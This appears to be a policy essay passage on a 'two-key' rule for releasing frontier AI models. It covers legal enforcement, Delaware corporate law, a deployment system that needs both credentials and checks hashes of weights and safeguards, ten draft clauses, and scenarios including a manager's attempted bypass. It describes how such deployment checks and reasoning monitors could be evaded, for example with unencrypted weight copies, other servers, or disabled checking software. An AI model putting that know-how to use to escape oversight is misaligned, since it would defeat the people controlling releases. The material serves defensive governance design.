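State law can give a company's policy some legal force. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. That is a small sum for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, though the embarrassment might hurt it more. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of its older policy, and a company that added a strict two-key rule to the enforceable document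 would risk penalties that its competitors avoid.

Anthropic's policy also has some internal enforcement. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. If an employee's report of a violation concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee must be able to send it to a board member. Both measures would normally take effect only after a release.

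### Delaware law after Moelis

A bylaw is harder to undo than a board resolution, especially if only stockholders can amend it, but directors who wanted to release a model over the committee's refusal could argue that a bylaw can't take that decision from them. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute lets the charter or the statute itself limit the board's authority, and it doesn't mention bylaws.

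Contracts were once open to the same challenge. In 2014, shortly before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, it signed an agreement requiring its board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking eighteen kinds of action. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that these requirements violated section 141(a), because restrictions that broad on a board belong in the charter. The judge noted that the bank could lawfully have achieved much the same result by issuing its founder a single "golden share" with special rights.

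Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) within months, effective August 1, 2024. It lets a company promise current or future stockholders that it will not take specified actions without the consent of named people or bodies. The board must receive something for the company in return, and courts won't enforce a promise that conflicts with the charter or that would be unlawful even in a charter. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign and carry out such a contract. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision because the pension fund had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether the original reading of section 141(a) was correct. Section 122(18) matters more than that case for new contracts.

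The section suits OpenAI's arrangement well. Because the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, the rules on board committees give it no power over the company. But the nonprofit is a stockholder, and the company can promise the nonprofit that it will seek the committee's approval. Other companies would need a suitable stockholder to receive such a promise. Anthropic's Trust, which holds a special class of shares, could probably fill that role.

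A contract binds a company only if the other party is willing to enforce it. Because the two boards overlap, largely the same people are on both sides of OpenAI's contract. These directors could agree to soften it, or decline to sue if the company broke it. The undertaking to California's attorney general is valuable mainly because it involves someone outside that group.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets, or amend its charter in ways that harm the nonprofit's special shares. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to an amendment that reduces the rights of those shares. Neither list includes changes to the safety committee's contract. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive its reportedly planned public share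 offering.

OpenAI could close much of this gap by moving the committee's right of consent into the company's charter and attaching it to the nonprofit's special shares. An amendment that removed the right would then reduce the rights of those shares, which would trigger the notice period and require the nonprofit's approval. A company without such a parent could issue a golden share to an independent trust. Delaware law would generally give the trust a separate vote on any amendment that harmed the share's special rights.

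The charter should contain only the two consents, the definition of a release, and the procedure for amendments. Deadlines and file formats belong in a contract or in written procedures, because a company with thousands of stockholders can't hold a stockholder vote every time it wants to move a deadline by a week. An undertaking to a public authority can back up the arrangement. Companies may dislike this because a regulator with power over one company's releases could use it for political ends. The risk would be smaller if the authority could only enforce the procedure and had no say over individual models.

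None of these documents can be enforced quickly. A court can order a company to take a model offline and can make the company pay afterwards, but it can't recall published weights.

### A deployment system that needs both credentials

Software can block a launch when someone attempts it. The best place for this check is the system that loads a model onto the servers customers use.

The process would start with a release file that describes exactly what the key holders are approving. It would contain hashes of the model's weights and of every safeguard, including the filters and monitors that run as separate programs. For Astra, those would include the system that reads the model's reasoning and stops potentially unauthorized actions. The file would also list which tools the model may use, who may have access to it, in which countries, and until what date.

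The chief executive and the committee would each sign the file with a credential stored on a separate physical device. Servers would check both signatures before loading the model and would keep checking while it ran. If an engineer swapped a filter for a looser one, the hashes would no longer match, and the servers would revert to the approved version.

If a server only checks signatures, someone with the weights can avoid the check by running them on a different server. The company could make that harder by encrypting the stored weights and giving the decryption key only to servers that present a properly signed file. Researchers also need to run unreleased models, so they would get the decryption key inside isolated test environments, under conditions the key holders had approved.

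Many of these controls exist for other purposes. Anthropic (2026) still displays plans from October 2024 that would require several people to authorize access to model weights, grant that access only temporarily, and demand a hardware device and a written justification each time. The plans also called for computers that run only approved software. They were non-binding and meant to prevent theft, but a company that can stop one employee from copying a model can use similar controls to stop one executive from launching it. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic goes further in one respect and envisages internal controls, at high levels of AI capability, that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO."

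The people who maintain the deployment system are its main vulnerability. If the chief executive can order an engineer to switch off the check, the chief executive can release a model without the committee's consent. Any change to the checking software should therefore require both credentials too, and every failed attempt to load a model should alert the committee directly. Withdrawing a model should still require only one credential.

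With these controls in place, a fault in the checking software could take a working product offline, and a lost device could delay a security fix. The key holders should keep sealed spare devices and practice using them. They also need a trustworthy summary of what they are signing, as the Bybit theft showed.

### Ten clauses

The draft below is for a company with a chief executive and a five-member committee. The periods are suggestions, and a company that releases one model a year could set longer ones.

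1. **Scope.** A release is any act that gives people outside the development team use of a model or a copy of its weights, gives a model new tools or permissions, loosens a safeguard below the approved floor, or lets a model act inside the company outside approved test conditions. Assessors working for a key holder are exempt. No release may happen unless the chief executive and the committee have both consented to it. If the scope is in doubt, the committee decides in writing.
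2. **Evidence.** Management gives both key holders the same complete file at the same time, including failed and unfinished tests. The committee may order its own tests and talk to any employee in private.
3. **Separate written views.** Before learning the other's view, each key holder records a provisional decision, the main reason for it, and an estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe. They then exchange views and decide.
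4. **Deadline.** The committee decides within three weeks of receiving a complete file, or one week for a limited preview. After a refusal, management may resubmit the same proposal after four weeks, or sooner with new evidence or a finished mitigation.
5. **Silence.** Silence is not consent. If the committee misses a deadline, the release waits and the chair explains the delay to the board in writing within two days.
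6. **Expiry.** Consent covers only the model, safeguards and access terms in the signed file, and lapses if the company has not used it within 60 days. Advance consent to a class of minor changes lasts six months and never covers publishing weights. No one may delegate a signature.
7. **Emergency withdrawal.** Either key holder may withdraw a model that could cause severe harm, and must give written evidence within three days. An arbiter whom both have named in advance decides within two weeks whether it stays offline. Either may also approve a change that only restricts a model, subject to the other's review within three days.
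8. **Recusal.** Anyone with a personal stake in a release discloses it and does not vote. Consent needs the votes of three members, however many attend. If the chief executive must step aside, the board names a director from outside the committee to hold that key for the release. Members who join after management submits a file may not vote on it.
9. **Record.** A log that neither key holder can alter stores the file, the written views and the decisions. An outside auditor may read all of it. The company publishes each key holder's decision and its date within a week of a launch or a final refusal.
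10. **Amendment.** Changes to this rule need the consent of both key holders and of the stockholder named in the charter, after 30 days' public notice. No change applies to a release already under review.

The clauses make refusal the default and provide no override, for the reasons given in the discussion of deadlock. They also assume committee members have secure terms and their own budget.

Clause 1 will cause the most arguments. A committee that decides the limits of its own power may stretch them, and a chief executive could reasonably fear that even a dispute over a button's color will go to the committee. The words "in doubt" restrain the committee a little, and the published record restrains it more. Letting management decide those limits would be worse, as the GPT-4 Turbo dispute suggests.

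### A routine release, a refusal and a bypass

Suppose the company wants to replace its office assistant with a version that handles spreadsheets better. Management submits the file on a Monday. The tests show no new dangerous capabilities, and the committee's own sample of raw answers matches the summary. Both key holders file favorable views on Tuesday of the following week and sign on Wednesday, and customers have the new version on Thursday. The committee has spent perhaps two days on the review.

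A month later, engineers compress the model to make it cheaper to run. Compression changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches and the servers reject the new version. The key holders had consented in advance to compression, provided that the compressed model passes the same safety tests. The testing system certifies that it does, and the servers accept the certificate, so the key holders don't need to meet.

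The next model is much stronger. It can browse the web and run code, and management has promised it to a large customer by June. The chief executive consents and puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 3%. Biologists hired by the committee got dangerous help from the model in 2 of 20 attempts, and the committee refuses consent by three votes to two. The chief executive complains that the biologists were far more skilled than a typical attacker, which may be true.

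Management cannot release the model, and resubmitting the same file would achieve nothing. Two weeks later, management proposes a preview for 300 vetted customers, without biology features. The access terms are different, so this counts as a new proposal, and the committee accepts it within the week. Engineers spend the next month strengthening the filter. If the biologists then fail, the full launch will probably go ahead in the summer. If they succeed again, the model stays in preview, and the chief executive has to explain the missed deadline to the customer. Appealing to the board would not help, because the directors cannot override the committee or change the rule for a release under review.

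Suppose instead that a senior manager tries to get around the refusal. He tells a partner company that it may begin a "regional trial" of the full model, and tells his own engineers that the lawyers have cleared it. An engineer asks for the committee's written exemption, and there isn't one. The manager then asks a colleague to send the model to the partner anyway. The partner's servers check for a signed file, find no signatures, and never receive the decryption key. The failed attempt triggers an alert to the committee's chair, who can ask the manager about it that afternoon.

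The bypass would succeed if the partner already had an unencrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from an engineering project that began before the company adopted the rule. The deployment system couldn't block a release on servers it didn't control. The committee would have to rely on the partner's contract and ask a court for an order, while people in one region were already using the model. A company that adopts a two-key rule should therefore begin by finding out who already has its weights.
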